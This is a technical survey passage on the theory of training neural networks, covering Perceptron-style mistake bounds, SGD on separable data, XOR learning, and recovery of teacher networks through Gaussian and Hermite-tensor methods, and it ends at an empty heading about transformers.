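The bound comes from a small ReLU network that computes $\max\big(0,\ h-\sum_i|x_i-c_i|\big)$, a spike of height $h$ around the point $c$. The number of weights is proportional to $d$, however narrow the spike is. If the cube is divided into $2N$ equal cells, at least half contain none of the $N$ samples, and a spike with height and width of order $N^{-1/d}$ fits inside an empty cell. The function and its negative are then both zero at every sample. A method given only these zeros must return the same answer for both, so its error on one of them is at least the spike's norm. The height contributes a factor of $N^{-1/d}$ to this norm, and the spike's volume, of order $1/N$, contributes $N^{-1/p}$.

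For the root-mean-square error with many input variables, the limit is close to $N^{-1/2}$, so an error ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many samples. Reducing the largest error takes far more. With 100 input variables, halving it takes $2^{100}$ times as many samples, again a factor of about $10^{30}$. These are worst cases over the whole class, and a target without hidden spikes may need far fewer samples. Grohs and colleagues also extend the limit to operator learning, where the inputs are functions, as in networks trained to solve differential equations. The exponent there is at most $1/p$, and the largest error over a compact set of input functions cannot be guaranteed to shrink as any power of $N$.

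## Linearly separable data and two-layer networks

If a flat boundary separates the two classes and every label is correct, linear programming finds such a boundary in polynomial time under any input distribution. None of the hardness results above applies here. Brutzkus, Globerson, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2017) proved in *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* that SGD can also train a depth-2 network on such data, with an error bound that does not depend on the network's width. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz criticized this proof a year later because the Perceptron could learn the same data.

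### The Perceptron's hundred mistakes

The Perceptron dates from the 1950s. It keeps a weight vector $w$, which starts at zero, and predicts the sign of $\langle w,x\rangle$. When it misclassifies an example $(x,y)$, with $y=\pm1$, it adds $yx$ to $w$. Otherwise it leaves $w$ unchanged.

Suppose every input has length 1 and some unit vector $u$ separates the classes with margin $\gamma$, meaning $y\langle u,x\rangle\ge\gamma$ for every example. The proof tracks two quantities over $M$ mistakes.

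- Alignment: each mistake adds $y\langle u,x\rangle\ge\gamma$ to $\langle u,w\rangle$, so the alignment is at least $\gamma M$.
- Length: each mistake changes $\|w\|^2$ by $2y\langle w,x\rangle+1$. The first term is zero or negative because the prediction was wrong, so $\|w\|^2\le M$.

A vector's inner product with a unit vector cannot exceed the vector's length, so $\gamma M\le\sqrt M$, which gives $M\le 1/\gamma^2$. With a margin of 0.1, the Perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, however many examples or input coordinates there are.

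### The same argument for a network

The network has $2k$ hidden neurons with the Leaky ReLU activation $\max(z,\alpha z)$, where $0<\alpha<1$, so a negative input gives a small negative output instead of zero. Half the neurons have output weight $+v$ and half have $-v$. These weights stay fixed while SGD trains the first layer, using one example at a time, a constant step size $\eta$, and the hinge loss $\max(0,\,1-yN(x))$, where $N(x)$ is the network's output. The first-layer weights therefore change only when the output has the wrong sign or an absolute value below 1.

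The loss is not convex, but the Perceptron argument still works. Let $W$ be the list of all trained weights, and let $W^*$ be the list with $u$ for every neuron whose output weight is positive and $-u$ for every other neuron.

1. An update moves each neuron along $\pm x$, scaled by $\eta v$ and by a slope of either 1 or $\alpha$. Every neuron moves towards its target direction by at least $\eta v\alpha\gamma$, so the alignment $\langle W,W^*\rangle$ grows by at least $2k\eta v\alpha\gamma$.
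2. The squared length of $W$ changes by $2\eta yN(x)$ plus at most $2k\eta^2v^2$. Since an update happens only when $yN(x)<1$, the increase is less than $2\eta+2k\eta^2v^2$.
3. The alignment grows in proportion to the number of updates, and the length grows only as its square root. The alignment can be at most $\sqrt{2k}$ times the length, so the updates must stop, and they stop only when every training example has zero loss.

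Brutzkus and colleagues choose $v=1/\sqrt{2k}$ and starting weights of at most that length per neuron. The width then cancels, and the number of updates is at most

$$\frac{1}{\alpha^2\gamma^2}\Big(1+\frac{2}{\eta}\Big)+O\big(\gamma^{-3/2}\big)$$

for fixed $\alpha$ and $\eta$. With a margin of 0.1, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\eta=1$, their full formula gives about 1,460 updates, whether the network has ten neurons or a million. With $\alpha=0.01$, a common setting in practice, it gives about 3.1 million. The bound approaches the Perceptron's 100 only as $\alpha$ approaches 1, where the neurons become linear, and the step size grows without limit.

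The bound is independent of the width because of the choice of $v$. With $v=1/k$ and the same step size, it would grow in proportion to the width.

### From few updates to small test error

For $n$ examples with $d$ coordinates each, a network with $k$ of about $n/d$ can fit any labels, including random ones, on almost any inputs. Some choices of weights therefore give zero training loss but arbitrarily bad test error.

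SGD avoids these weights because so few examples affect its result. The final weights depend only on the starting weights and on the examples that triggered updates. The remaining examples act as a test set, and the network classifies all of them correctly. If there are at most $M$ updates, a standard compression bound says that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error on new data is at most

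$$\frac{8M}{n}\ln\frac n\delta .$$

For 5% error and 99% confidence, the formula requires about 4.7 million examples with 1,460 updates and about 270,000 with the Perceptron's 100 updates.

Brutzkus and colleagues trained the network on 3,000 MNIST images of handwritten 3s and 5s, each with 784 pixels, and tested it on another 1,000. They chose the images so that a flat boundary separates the two digits. They used 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden neurons, with 40 runs at each width. SGD reached a global minimum of the training loss at every width, and the test error stayed low. Even the narrowest network had 7,840 trained weights, more than two for every training image, and the widest had 784,000.

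This agrees with the theorem, but the bound is far too loose to predict it. With 3,000 examples and 99% confidence, the bound falls below the 50% error of random guessing only if SGD makes at most 14 updates.

### Plain ReLU can get stuck

The bound becomes infinite as $\alpha$ goes to zero and the activation becomes the plain ReLU. A better proof could not fix this, because for every finite separable data set, Brutzkus and colleagues construct a local minimum with average loss above one half. At that minimum, at least half the examples get zero output from every neuron, so they contribute nothing to the gradient, and the rest already have zero loss.

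SGD can also get stuck from a random start. This can happen with $d$ mutually orthogonal inputs, all labelled $+1$. SGD never fits an example if all $k$ neurons with positive output weight start out inactive on it, which has probability $2^{-k}$. Updates on the other examples cannot activate these neurons on it, because the inputs are orthogonal. With 1,000 inputs, SGD fails with at least 99% probability if $k\le7$ and succeeds with at least 99% probability if $k\ge18$. Extra width makes training easier here, even though the task is only to give every input the same label.

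Wang, Giannakis and Chen (2018), in *Learning ReLU Networks on Linearly Separable Data*, responded with a version of SGD that uses random noise to train plain ReLU networks. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) needs no added noise and trains both layers, but assumes Gaussian inputs. It proves that gradient descent on a network of two ReLUs learns a linear function from a finite sample reused at every step. With only two neurons, Gaussian starting weights fail with a probability that does not shrink, so the proof uses a slightly modified starting distribution.

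### Was the network needed?

Brutzkus and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that separable data does not require a large network. They wanted to know whether a network with more weights than examples would overfit when a much simpler predictor would do. The Perceptron bound doesn't answer this question because it applies only to a single linear boundary, and a network with a hidden layer can fit labels that no linear boundary can.

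This is a good reply, but the contrast is weaker than it sounds. The Perceptron bound does not depend on the number of input coordinates, so it already covers linear predictors with more weights than examples. The network theorem extends this to a model with a hidden layer and a non-convex loss. Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018), in *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers*, count it as an improper PAC result, since it assumes nothing about the inputs beyond separability. They describe it as a theorem about ReLU networks, but the proof works only for Leaky ReLU.

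Sarussi, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *Towards Understanding Learning in Neural Networks with Linear Teachers*, later extended the optimization result to the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification. They found that the learned network is often approximately linear, and proved this for the case where the hidden neurons' weights converge to two clusters. If the network is approximately linear, it avoids overfitting largely by not using its extra capacity.

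### Which separator gradient descent selects

Many flat boundaries can separate the same data. Training with the hinge loss stops once every output is large enough, so the boundary it reaches depends on the starting weights and the order of the examples. The logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the label times the output, never reaches zero, so training never stops. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2018) proved that with this loss the direction of a linear predictor's weights converges to that of the separator with the largest margin.

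This happens because the weights keep growing. Once $\|w\|$ is large, an example at distance $m$ from the boundary contributes about $e^{-\|w\|m}$ to the loss. The nearest examples then supply almost all of the gradient, which turns the boundary away from them. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), the shortfall from the best margin shrinks only as $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. Normalized gradient descent, which takes larger steps as the gradient shrinks, improves the rate to $1/t$.

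Other optimizers can select other separators. Adam divides each step by a running measure of gradient size plus a small constant. If the constant stays fixed, Adam also finds the usual maximum-margin separator. Without the constant, it maximizes the margin relative to the largest single weight instead of the weights' overall length. For a single example $(1,\,0.1)$ labelled $+1$, Adam finds the direction $(1,\,0.1)$ with the fixed constant and $(1,\,1)$ without it. Muon treats the weights as a matrix and, in its exact form, maximizes the margin relative to the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector (*From Spectral to Frobenius*, 2026). A theorem about plain gradient descent may therefore describe the wrong boundary for a model trained with Adam or Muon.

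The guarantees are weaker for deep networks. In 2020 Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li proved a version for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. It applies only once the training loss is small, and the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin but may not attain it. For ReLU networks, the result covers only gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. *Position* notes that a smoothed version of the margin kept growing during training in Lyu and Li's experiments on MNIST and on CIFAR's small colour photographs.

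Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, removed several of these restrictions for one very small problem. The inputs are $-1$, $0$ and $1$ with labels $+$, $-$, $+$, which no single threshold separates. The network is

$$f(x)=\max(0,\,wx+b)+\max(0,\,-wx+b)+g.$$

The analysis covers gradient descent with steps large enough that the loss sometimes rises. As long as the weights stay in the region $|w|>|b|$, $(|w|,b,g)$ converges in direction to $(2,0,-1)$. This puts the boundary at $|x|=\tfrac12$, halfway between the classes, and the loss falls as $5/(\eta t)$. If $b$ drops to $-|w|$ or below, both neurons are inactive on all three points and training never recovers, the same failure as with plain ReLU. The result describes the whole course of training exactly, but only for a model with three parameters trained on three examples.

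### Noisy labels

*Provable Generalization of SGD-trained Neural Networks of Any Width* (Frei, Cao and Gu, 2021) moves to the agnostic setting and lets an adversary corrupt some of the labels. The network again has Leaky ReLU activations and a fixed output layer, but it can have any width and any starting weights. For Gaussian inputs, and many other distributions that don't concentrate near a boundary, SGD reaches an error of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{OPT}}$ at some point during training, up to logarithmic factors, where $\mathrm{OPT}$ is the error of the best linear boundary. If that boundary errs on 1% of inputs, the bound is around 10%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the clean data have a margin $\gamma$, the bound improves to order $\mathrm{OPT}/\gamma$.

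The proof again uses the Perceptron argument, with the best linear boundary as the target direction. The guarantee holds at some point in training, possibly an early one, and does not cover what happens if training continues until the network also fits the wrong labels.

Benign overfitting, in which a model fits wrong labels exactly but still predicts well on new data, can occur without a hidden layer. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) gives conditions under which it occurs for the maximum-margin linear classifier when the inputs have many coordinates. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) proves it for ReLU networks when the inputs have a fixed number of coordinates and are spread evenly over a sphere. Some neurons start out active only on tiny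 patches of the sphere, where they produce narrow spikes that fit the noise and leave the rest of the function almost unchanged. This initialization is very different from the standard one.

### XOR: separable only by a non-linear rule

The objection about the Perceptron disappears if no flat boundary does better than guessing. The standard test case is XOR, with inputs $x\in\{-1,1\}^d$ and label $y=-x_1x_2$. This is the lamp puzzle with two connected switches. Four ReLUs can compute the label, since

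$$-x_1x_2=\tfrac12\big(|x_1-x_2|-|x_1+x_2|\big)$$

and $|z|=\max(0,z)+\max(0,-z)$.

Glasgow (2023) proved in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* that ordinary SGD on both layers of a ReLU network learns XOR from about $d$ examples, times a power of $\log d$. Training has two phases. While the outputs are small, the neurons barely influence each other, and in some of them the component along one of the four useful directions grows exponentially. Because the second layer is also trained, these neurons then get larger output weights, which makes them grow even faster until they dominate the network.

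The neural tangent kernel needs on the order of $d^2$ examples for the same task, so this is an advantage over a fixed set of features. The advantage may appear only at very large $d$, because the theorem allows a high power of the logarithm. At $d=1{,}000$, a fourth power of the logarithm would cancel the gain. A simpler method, trying all 499,500 pairs of coordinates, needs only about 355 examples for 5% error and 99% confidence, by the counting formula used for the switches. But that search depends on knowing the coordinate axes, whereas SGD works equally well on rotated data. Glasgow notes that any method unaffected by rotation needs about $d$ examples.

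*Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) extends Glasgow's result from Boolean inputs, which all lie well away from the boundary, to Gaussian inputs, some of which lie arbitrarily close to it. Real classes often have points near the boundary too, and the paper gives the overlap of handwritten 4s and 9s as an example. The number of examples needed is still about $d$ times a power of $\log d$, and the network correctly classifies points at any fixed distance from the boundary with high probability. However, the bound on the average loss shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{\log\log d}$, which is 0.72 at $d=1{,}000$ and 0.43 at $d=10^{100}$.

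A noisy version replaces the corners with four Gaussian clusters, centred at $\pm\mu_1$ for one class and $\pm\mu_2$ for the other, and flips a constant fraction of the labels. *Random Feature Amplification* (2022) proves that a ReLU network with a trained first layer learns this distribution despite the noise. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, studied clusters that are harder to tell apart. After one step of gradient descent, their network is close to a linear classifier. It fits every training label, including the flipped ones, but does no better than guessing on new data. After more steps it still fits the flipped labels, but its error on clean new data is almost zero, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

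Together, the conditions require the number of input coordinates to exceed $n^{5.02}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. For 100 examples, that is at least 11 billion coordinates, even with every unspecified constant set to 1. The guarantee also covers only the first $\sqrt n$ steps, or ten steps for 100 examples.

Learning takes far fewer examples when the clusters are farther apart. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) proves that only about $(\log d)^2$ examples are enough when the squared distance between cluster centres grows in proportion to $d$. The proof is for networks with polynomial activations, trained one layer at a time with a single gradient step on the first layer.

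All these XOR results assume that no linear rule predicts the label. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, added a third coordinate, a shortcut that agrees with the XOR label on all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples. They trained both layers of a ReLU network with ordinary SGD. If $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$, the network learns the shortcut exponentially fast, which suppresses the XOR signal. Given enough examples to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent, the network is right on almost every input where the shortcut agrees with the label and wrong on almost every input where it does not. For constant $\lambda$, they have only preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR too but keeps the shortcut.

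## Gaussian inputs and a teacher network to be recovered

In the XOR results, one fixed rule produces the labels, but in a larger family of guarantees they come from a neural network called the teacher. The learner knows the teacher's architecture but not its weights, and must either predict its outputs or recover the weights.

Most of these theorems also assume standard Gaussian inputs, where each coordinate is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Theorists assume this because it gives short formulas for the averages they need.

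### Two neurons and the angle between them

The standard Gaussian density depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the inputs leaves the distribution unchanged. For two neurons with weight vectors $u$ and $v$, the average product of their outputs therefore depends only on the lengths of $u$ and $v$ and the angle $t$ between them, whatever the input dimension.

For ReLU neurons with unit weight vectors, the calculation takes place in the plane that contains $u$ and $v$. In polar coordinates the two weighted sums are $r\cos\varphi$ and $r\cos(\varphi-t)$, where the direction $\varphi$ is uniform and $r^2$ averages 2. Both sums are positive on an arc of length $\pi-t$, and integrating their product over that arc gives

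$$\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\langle u,x\rangle)\max(0,\langle v,x\rangle)\big]=\frac{\sin t+(\pi-t)\cos t}{2\pi}.$$

The average is 0.5 when the vectors coincide, about 0.304 at 60 degrees, and 0 when they point in opposite directions. *Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs* (Brutzkus and Globerson, 2017) bases a convergence proof on the formula, which it takes from a 2009 paper by Youngmin Cho and Lawrence Saul.

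Now let $v$ be the teacher and $w$ the learner, both of length 1. The average squared error is $0.5+0.5$ minus twice the average product, or

$$1-\frac{\sin t+(\pi-t)\cos t}{\pi}.$$

At 60 degrees this is about 0.39, at 30 degrees 0.12, and at 10 degrees 0.015. Its slope in $t$ is $(\pi-t)\sin t/\pi$, which is positive between 0 and 180 degrees, so there are no false minima in that range. In high dimensions a random starting vector is almost perpendicular to the teacher, where the slope is about one half. The learner therefore gets a strong signal from the start, unlike when learning a parity of fair coins.

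Gradient descent may also change the length of $w$, so a full argument has to look at the actual step. With step size $\eta$ it is

$$w\ \leftarrow\ \Big(1-\eta+\frac{\eta\sin t}{\pi\|w\|}\Big)\,w+\eta\Big(1-\frac t\pi\Big)\,v.$$

For $\eta<1$ both coefficients are positive, so each step rescales $w$ and adds a positive multiple of $v$. This reduces the angle between $w$ and $v$ unless $w$ starts exactly opposite $v$. If $w$ starts with unit length at 60 degrees from $v$, one step with $\eta=0.5$ reduces the angle to about 40 degrees and the error from 0.39 to 0.18.

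### A filter shared across the input

Brutzkus and Globerson extended this argument to a convolutional network. The network splits the input into $k$ separate blocks, applies the same weight vector, called a filter, to each, passes the results through ReLUs and averages them. If the inputs can follow any distribution, finding a filter with nearly zero loss is NP-complete. Their proof adapts the set-splitting problem, with $k$ subsets instead of two.

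With Gaussian inputs, different blocks are independent, and the population loss again depends only on the filter's length and its angle to the teacher's filter $w^*$. For $k>1$ the loss has one global minimum at $w^*$, a local maximum at zero, and a flat saddle point in the direction opposite $w^*$. The angle shrinks at every step, so gradient descent moves away from the saddle. Brutzkus and Globerson proved that gradient descent from a random start reaches a loss of order $\varepsilon$ in about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, with probability as close to 1 as desired. The proof uses the exact population gradient.

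They also tested both cases experimentally. They encoded a set-splitting problem with 40 elements and 760 subsets in 800 training examples, then used the filter that solves it to label 800 Gaussian inputs. AdaGrad, a version of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes, recovered the filter from the Gaussian data. On the set-splitting data, it stopped at a loss of 0.06, not much better than the 0.1 or so that an all-zero filter gets.

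The result fails when a layer applies its filters to overlapping blocks, as real convolutional layers usually do. Brutzkus and Globerson studied a two-weight filter that slides along the input one position at a time, with $w^*$ proportional to $(-1,1)$. With probability at least one quarter, gradient descent starts in a region that it never leaves, where the best filter is a slightly shortened copy of $-w^*$.

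A short calculation explains the trap. The teacher's filter measures how much the input rises between neighboring positions, and the reversed filter measures how much it falls. The total rise minus the total fall along a sequence equals the last value minus the first, so the two filters' average outputs over $k$ positions differ only by that difference divided by $k$. The reversed filter is completely wrong as a recovered weight vector, but its squared error is only $\|w^*\|^2/k^2$.

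The evidence for longer filters came from experiments, without a theorem. Across more than 1,200 teacher filters, a random start led to the global minimum with probability at least $1/17$ in every setting. At that rate, at least one of 50 random starts would reach the global minimum about 95% of the time.

### Hermite polynomials

The angle formula is specific to ReLUs. For other activations, and for networks with several different neurons, theorists use Hermite polynomials, which play the role for Gaussian inputs that sines and cosines play for periodic signals. The first few are

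$$He_0=1,\quad He_1=z,\quad He_2=z^2-1,\quad He_3=z^3-3z,\quad He_4=z^4-6z^2+3.$$

When $z$ is standard Gaussian, the product of any two different Hermite polynomials averages zero, and $He_k^2$ averages $k!$. Any function $\phi$ whose square has a finite average then has a Hermite expansion

$$\phi(z)=\sum_{k\ge0}\frac{c_k}{k!}\,He_k(z),\qquad c_k=\mathbb E[\phi(z)\,He_k(z)].$$

For the ReLU, $c_0=c_2=1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.399$ and $c_1=0.5$. The third coefficient is zero, as is every later odd one, and $c_4\approx-0.399$.

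Different orders also stay separate when the two inputs are different projections of the same Gaussian vector. For unit vectors at angle $t$, the average of $He_j(\langle u,x\rangle)\,He_k(\langle v,x\rangle)$ is $k!\,(\cos t)^k$ if $j=k$ and zero otherwise. The average product of two ReLU neurons is therefore

$$\frac1{2\pi}+\frac{\cos t}{4}+\frac{\cos^2t}{4\pi}+\frac{\cos^4t}{48\pi}+\cdots$$

At 60 degrees these four terms already add up to 0.3045, which agrees with the exact formula to four decimal places.

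For a function of a vector $x$, the coefficient of order $k$ is an array with $k$ indices, called a tensor. Order 1 gives a list of numbers, order 2 a matrix, and order 3 a cube. If a depth-2 network has unit weight vectors $w_i$, output weights $a_i$ and no added constants, its coefficient of order $k$ is $c_k\sum_i a_i\,w_i^{\otimes k}$, where $w^{\otimes k}$ is the array of all products of $k$ coordinates of $w$. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations* (Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan, 2021) writes the population loss as a sum over orders, whose terms are the squared distances between the teacher's tensor and the learner's, divided by $k!$. Gradient descent on this loss adjusts the weights to match all the tensors at once, while a moment method estimates a few of them from the data and solves for the weights directly.

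### Reading the weights off averages

For a single ReLU neuron with weight vector $v$, the moment method requires no training. The average of $y\,x$, the label times the input, equals $v/2$, so doubling it gives the teacher's weights.

Some proofs about gradient descent use this fact implicitly. Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods*, point out that two earlier analyses start the learner at exactly zero and assign the ReLU a positive slope there. The first gradient is then proportional to that same average, so a single step can nearly recover the teacher's weights. If the learner starts close to zero but not exactly at it, the gradient may point in a different direction.

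With several neurons, the average of $y\,x$ gives only the combination $\frac12\sum_i a_iw_i$. The second-order matrix $\sum_i a_i\,w_iw_i^{\top}$ generally gives the subspace that the weight vectors span, but it may not determine the vectors themselves. Higher-order tensors can identify vectors that a matrix cannot. Suppose there are two perpendicular unit vectors with equal output weights. Along a direction in their plane at angle $\theta$ to the first vector, the matrix gives $\cos^2\theta+\sin^2\theta=1$ for every $\theta$, so any other perpendicular pair in the plane fits equally well. The fourth-order tensor gives $\cos^4\theta+\sin^4\theta$, which is 1 along the two vectors and one half midway between them.

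*Beating the Perils of Non-Convexity* (Janzamin, Sedghi and Anandkumar, 2015) turned this observation into a learning guarantee for depth-2 networks with smooth, S-shaped activations. The algorithm averages the product of the label and a third-order function of the input, then splits the resulting tensor into one piece per hidden neuron, which gives the direction of that neuron's weight vector. The inputs don't have to be Gaussian, but the learner must know their density, because the third-order function is computed from the density's derivatives. This is realistic when an experimenter chooses the inputs, as in a drug trial or a poll, but for photographs, estimating the density is at least as hard as the original learning problem.

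Even with Gaussian inputs, the number of examples in their bound grows roughly as $k\,d^3/\varepsilon^2$ for $k$ neurons and $d$ input coordinates, apart from factors that depend on how close the weight vectors are to being linearly dependent. For ten neurons, the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, and $\varepsilon=0.1$, these terms alone come to about $5\times10^{11}$, compared with the 60,000 training images in MNIST.

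### A tensor start, then gradient descent

Zhong, Song and colleagues (2017), in *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks*, made recovery less demanding by using the tensor method only to find a starting point near the teacher's weights. In that region the training loss curves upward in every direction, and gradient descent shrinks the error by a constant factor per step.

They also avoid building the full $d\times d\times d$ array. A second-order matrix first identifies the $k$-dimensional subspace that contains the weight vectors. The algorithm then estimates the third-order tensor only within that subspace, where it has $k^3$ entries. With ten neurons and 784 inputs, this means 1,000 entries instead of 482 million. The total number of examples falls to

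$$d\,\log(1/\varepsilon)\cdot\mathrm{poly}(k,\lambda,\log d).$$

The theorem requires Gaussian inputs, noiseless labels, no more hidden neurons than input coordinates, and linearly independent weight vectors. Each gradient step must use fresh examples. The activation must be smooth, so the complete guarantee covers the squared ReLU, $\max(0,z)^2$, but not the ReLU.

A large $\lambda$ can make the bound useless. A weight matrix stretches vectors by different amounts in different directions, and $\lambda$ is the product of these stretching factors, each divided by the smallest. It equals 1 if the weight vectors are perpendicular and of equal length. With 50 neurons and stretching factors spread evenly from 1 to 2, a range most numerical analysts would consider harmless, $\lambda$ is about 230 million.

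The algorithm did better in experiments than this suggests. With five squared-ReLU neurons and between 10 and 100 inputs, the number of examples needed for reliable recovery grew in proportion to the number of inputs, and the algorithm worked without fresh data at each step. Zhong and colleagues then compared starting points, using 10 inputs and 10,000 examples. Gradient descent converged fastest from the tensor start. It also converged from random first-layer weights when the output weights were set to their true values. When both layers started at random, as in ordinary training, it did not converge even with more steps. The theorem therefore covers a different procedure from the one practitioners use.

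*Learning One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks via Gradient Descent* (2018) extended the two-stage approach to plain ReLUs and noisy labels. After tensor initialization, gradient descent again reduces the error by a constant factor at each step, down to a level that depends on the noise and the sample size.

### Neurons with biases

The constant $b_i$ in a neuron's weighted sum, called its bias, creates a new problem, because some pieces of a tensor may vanish. Awasthi and colleagues showed that for ReLUs with unit weight vectors and $k\ge2$, the coefficient of order $k$ is

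$$\sum_i(-1)^k\,a_i\,He_{k-2}(b_i)\,\frac{e^{-b_i^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\;w_i^{\otimes k}.$$

A neuron with bias 0 is missing from the third-order tensor, since $He_1(0)=0$. One with bias 1 or $-1$ is missing from the fourth-order tensor, since $He_2(b)=b^2-1$ is zero at both values. But consecutive Hermite polynomials are never zero at the same point, so every neuron appears in at least one of the two tensors. When the weight vectors are linearly independent, the algorithm runs as follows.

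1. Estimate the coefficients of orders 1 to 4 by averaging the label times the matching Hermite polynomials of the input.
2. Decompose the third- and fourth-order tensors with Jennrich's algorithm. It combines the slices of a tensor with two sets of random weights to get two matrices, and finds the pieces from the eigenvectors of one matrix times the inverse of the other.
3. Merge the two lists and delete duplicates. This leaves every $w_i$, possibly with the wrong sign.
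4. Solve linear equations for each neuron's share of the second- and third-order coefficients. Minus the ratio of the third-order share to the second-order share is the bias, and the second-order share then gives $a_i$.
5. Use the first-order coefficient to correct the signs.

Awasthi and colleagues proved that a polynomial number of examples is enough to recover all the parameters, provided that no bias is too large. Some limit is necessary because a neuron with bias $-5$ is active on only about one Gaussian input in 3.5 million, so a sample of ordinary size is unlikely to include an input that activates it. A neuron with a large positive bias is almost always active and behaves like a linear function. Several of these together also behave like a single linear function, so their individual parameters are hard to recover. Prediction does not require recovering them, and the algorithm replaces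 all such neurons with a linear function, using at most two extra hidden neurons.

The algorithm can also handle more hidden neurons than inputs if the weights contain a little random noise, but it then needs higher-order tensors. It works only for networks of depth 2, and the hardness results for depth 3 still hold.

### Polynomial time on paper

All of these algorithms are formally efficient, but few people use them to train networks. One obstacle is the size of the tensors. For 784 inputs, a full fourth-order tensor has $3.8\times10^{11}$ entries, about 16 billion of them distinct, and the learner must estimate them accurately from data. Projecting onto a small subspace avoids estimating the full tensor only when the network has few hidden neurons.

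Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, describe the same gap between polynomial time and practical use across their field. Their main example is the sum-of-squares method, which replaces a hard polynomial optimization problem with a larger convex one. Raising the degree makes the replacement more accurate, and theorists use the method to prove that polynomial-time algorithms can reach nearly optimal accuracy. But with $n$ variables and degree $q$, the memory grows as $n^q$. Maleki and colleagues quote a 2014 assessment that 100 variables at degree 6 would need something like a petabyte. Its author had struggled to run even 16 variables at degree 4 on a university cluster. Since $16^4$ is only 65,536, that difficulty must also come from factors that the notation hides.

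Moment methods have a second weakness that has nothing to do with size. Gradient descent can run on any data, and the Gaussian assumption enters only in the proof. A moment method has the assumption built into its formulas, so it can go wrong as soon as the assumption fails. Suppose that the inputs are fair coin flips with values $\pm1$, which have the same mean and variance as standard Gaussians, and that the target is simply linear, $y=\langle v,x\rangle$. Under Gaussian inputs its third-order Hermite tensor would be zero, correctly indicating that there are no hidden neurons to find. Under coin flips, the same average comes out as

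$$-2\sum_j v_j\,e_j^{\otimes3},$$

where $e_j$ is the vector with a 1 in place $j$ and 0 elsewhere. A tensor decomposition would then report a separate hidden neuron for every input coordinate with a non-zero weight, and none of them exists.

### Without the Gaussian

For a single ReLU, we can show that gradient descent makes progress without a formula for averages over the inputs. Suppose the learner $w$ is active on an example $x$. If the teacher $v$ is also active, the gradient step reduces the difference between $w$ and $v$ along $x$. If the teacher is inactive, the step reduces $\langle w,x\rangle$, which is positive while $\langle v,x\rangle$ is not. In both cases, a small enough step brings $w$ closer to $v$, unless the two already agree on that example. A wrong prediction produces no update only when the learner is inactive and the teacher is active.

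Du, Lee and Tian (2017), in *When is a Convolutional Filter Easy To Learn?*, built a theorem on this observation. For one neuron, they require that the inputs on which learner and teacher are both active spread out in every direction. Convergence is faster when the spread is more even. For a convolutional filter, whose patches may now overlap, they also require the patches within one input to resemble each other. Otherwise the learner could be active on one patch and the teacher on another, and the errors would interfere. Gradient descent then recovers the teacher's filter if the starting point is closer to that filter than the zero vector is. A small random start is close enough with probability just under one half for a single neuron, and at least one quarter for a filter under their conditions, so a few restarts are enough.

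Du and colleagues tested the result on MNIST images, with labels from a known filter. SGD brought the loss close to zero but often settled on a different filter. They suggest that the images lie near a low-dimensional surface, on which the two filters give the same outputs. In support, they found that filters on the straight line between the learned filter and the true one had a similarly low loss. If they are right, the data violate the theorem's condition on spread, which fails for inputs confined to fewer dimensions. The learned filter would still predict well because it differs from the true one in directions in which the images hardly vary.

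Gradient methods need some condition on the inputs even to learn a single neuron. Yehudai and Shamir constructed a distribution on $d$ inputs, each with a single non-zero coordinate equal to 1 or $-1$. If the starting weights are independent, the neuron starts inactive on each input with probability at least one half. It stays inactive on those inputs, as happened with plain ReLU networks on orthogonal inputs, but a single neuron has no extra width to compensate. With probability exponentially close to 1 in $d$, at least a quarter of the inputs never activate the neuron, and the loss never falls below a quarter of the loss from always outputting zero.

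Learning a single neuron is itself easy, since Isotron, an algorithm by Adam Kalai and Ravi Sastry, does it under minimal assumptions. The difficulty comes from using gradient descent with the ReLU, whose gradient is zero for negative inputs.

Yehudai and Shamir proved that gradient methods succeed with constant probability if the inputs are sufficiently spread out and the activation satisfies a weak monotonicity condition, as all the standard ones do. For a ReLU and any rotationally symmetric input distribution, Gaussian or not, they proved success with high probability, using the fact that the angle between the learned and teacher weight vectors always decreases.

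That fact can fail when the Gaussian has a non-zero mean, as in their experiments, where the angle sometimes rose. Raw images also have a non-zero mean, because pixel intensities are never negative. Subtracting the mean does not restore the theorem, because a teacher with no bias on the original inputs has one on the centred inputs. Later tests have directly examined whether real data resemble a Gaussian in the respects that matter.

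### A transformer as the student

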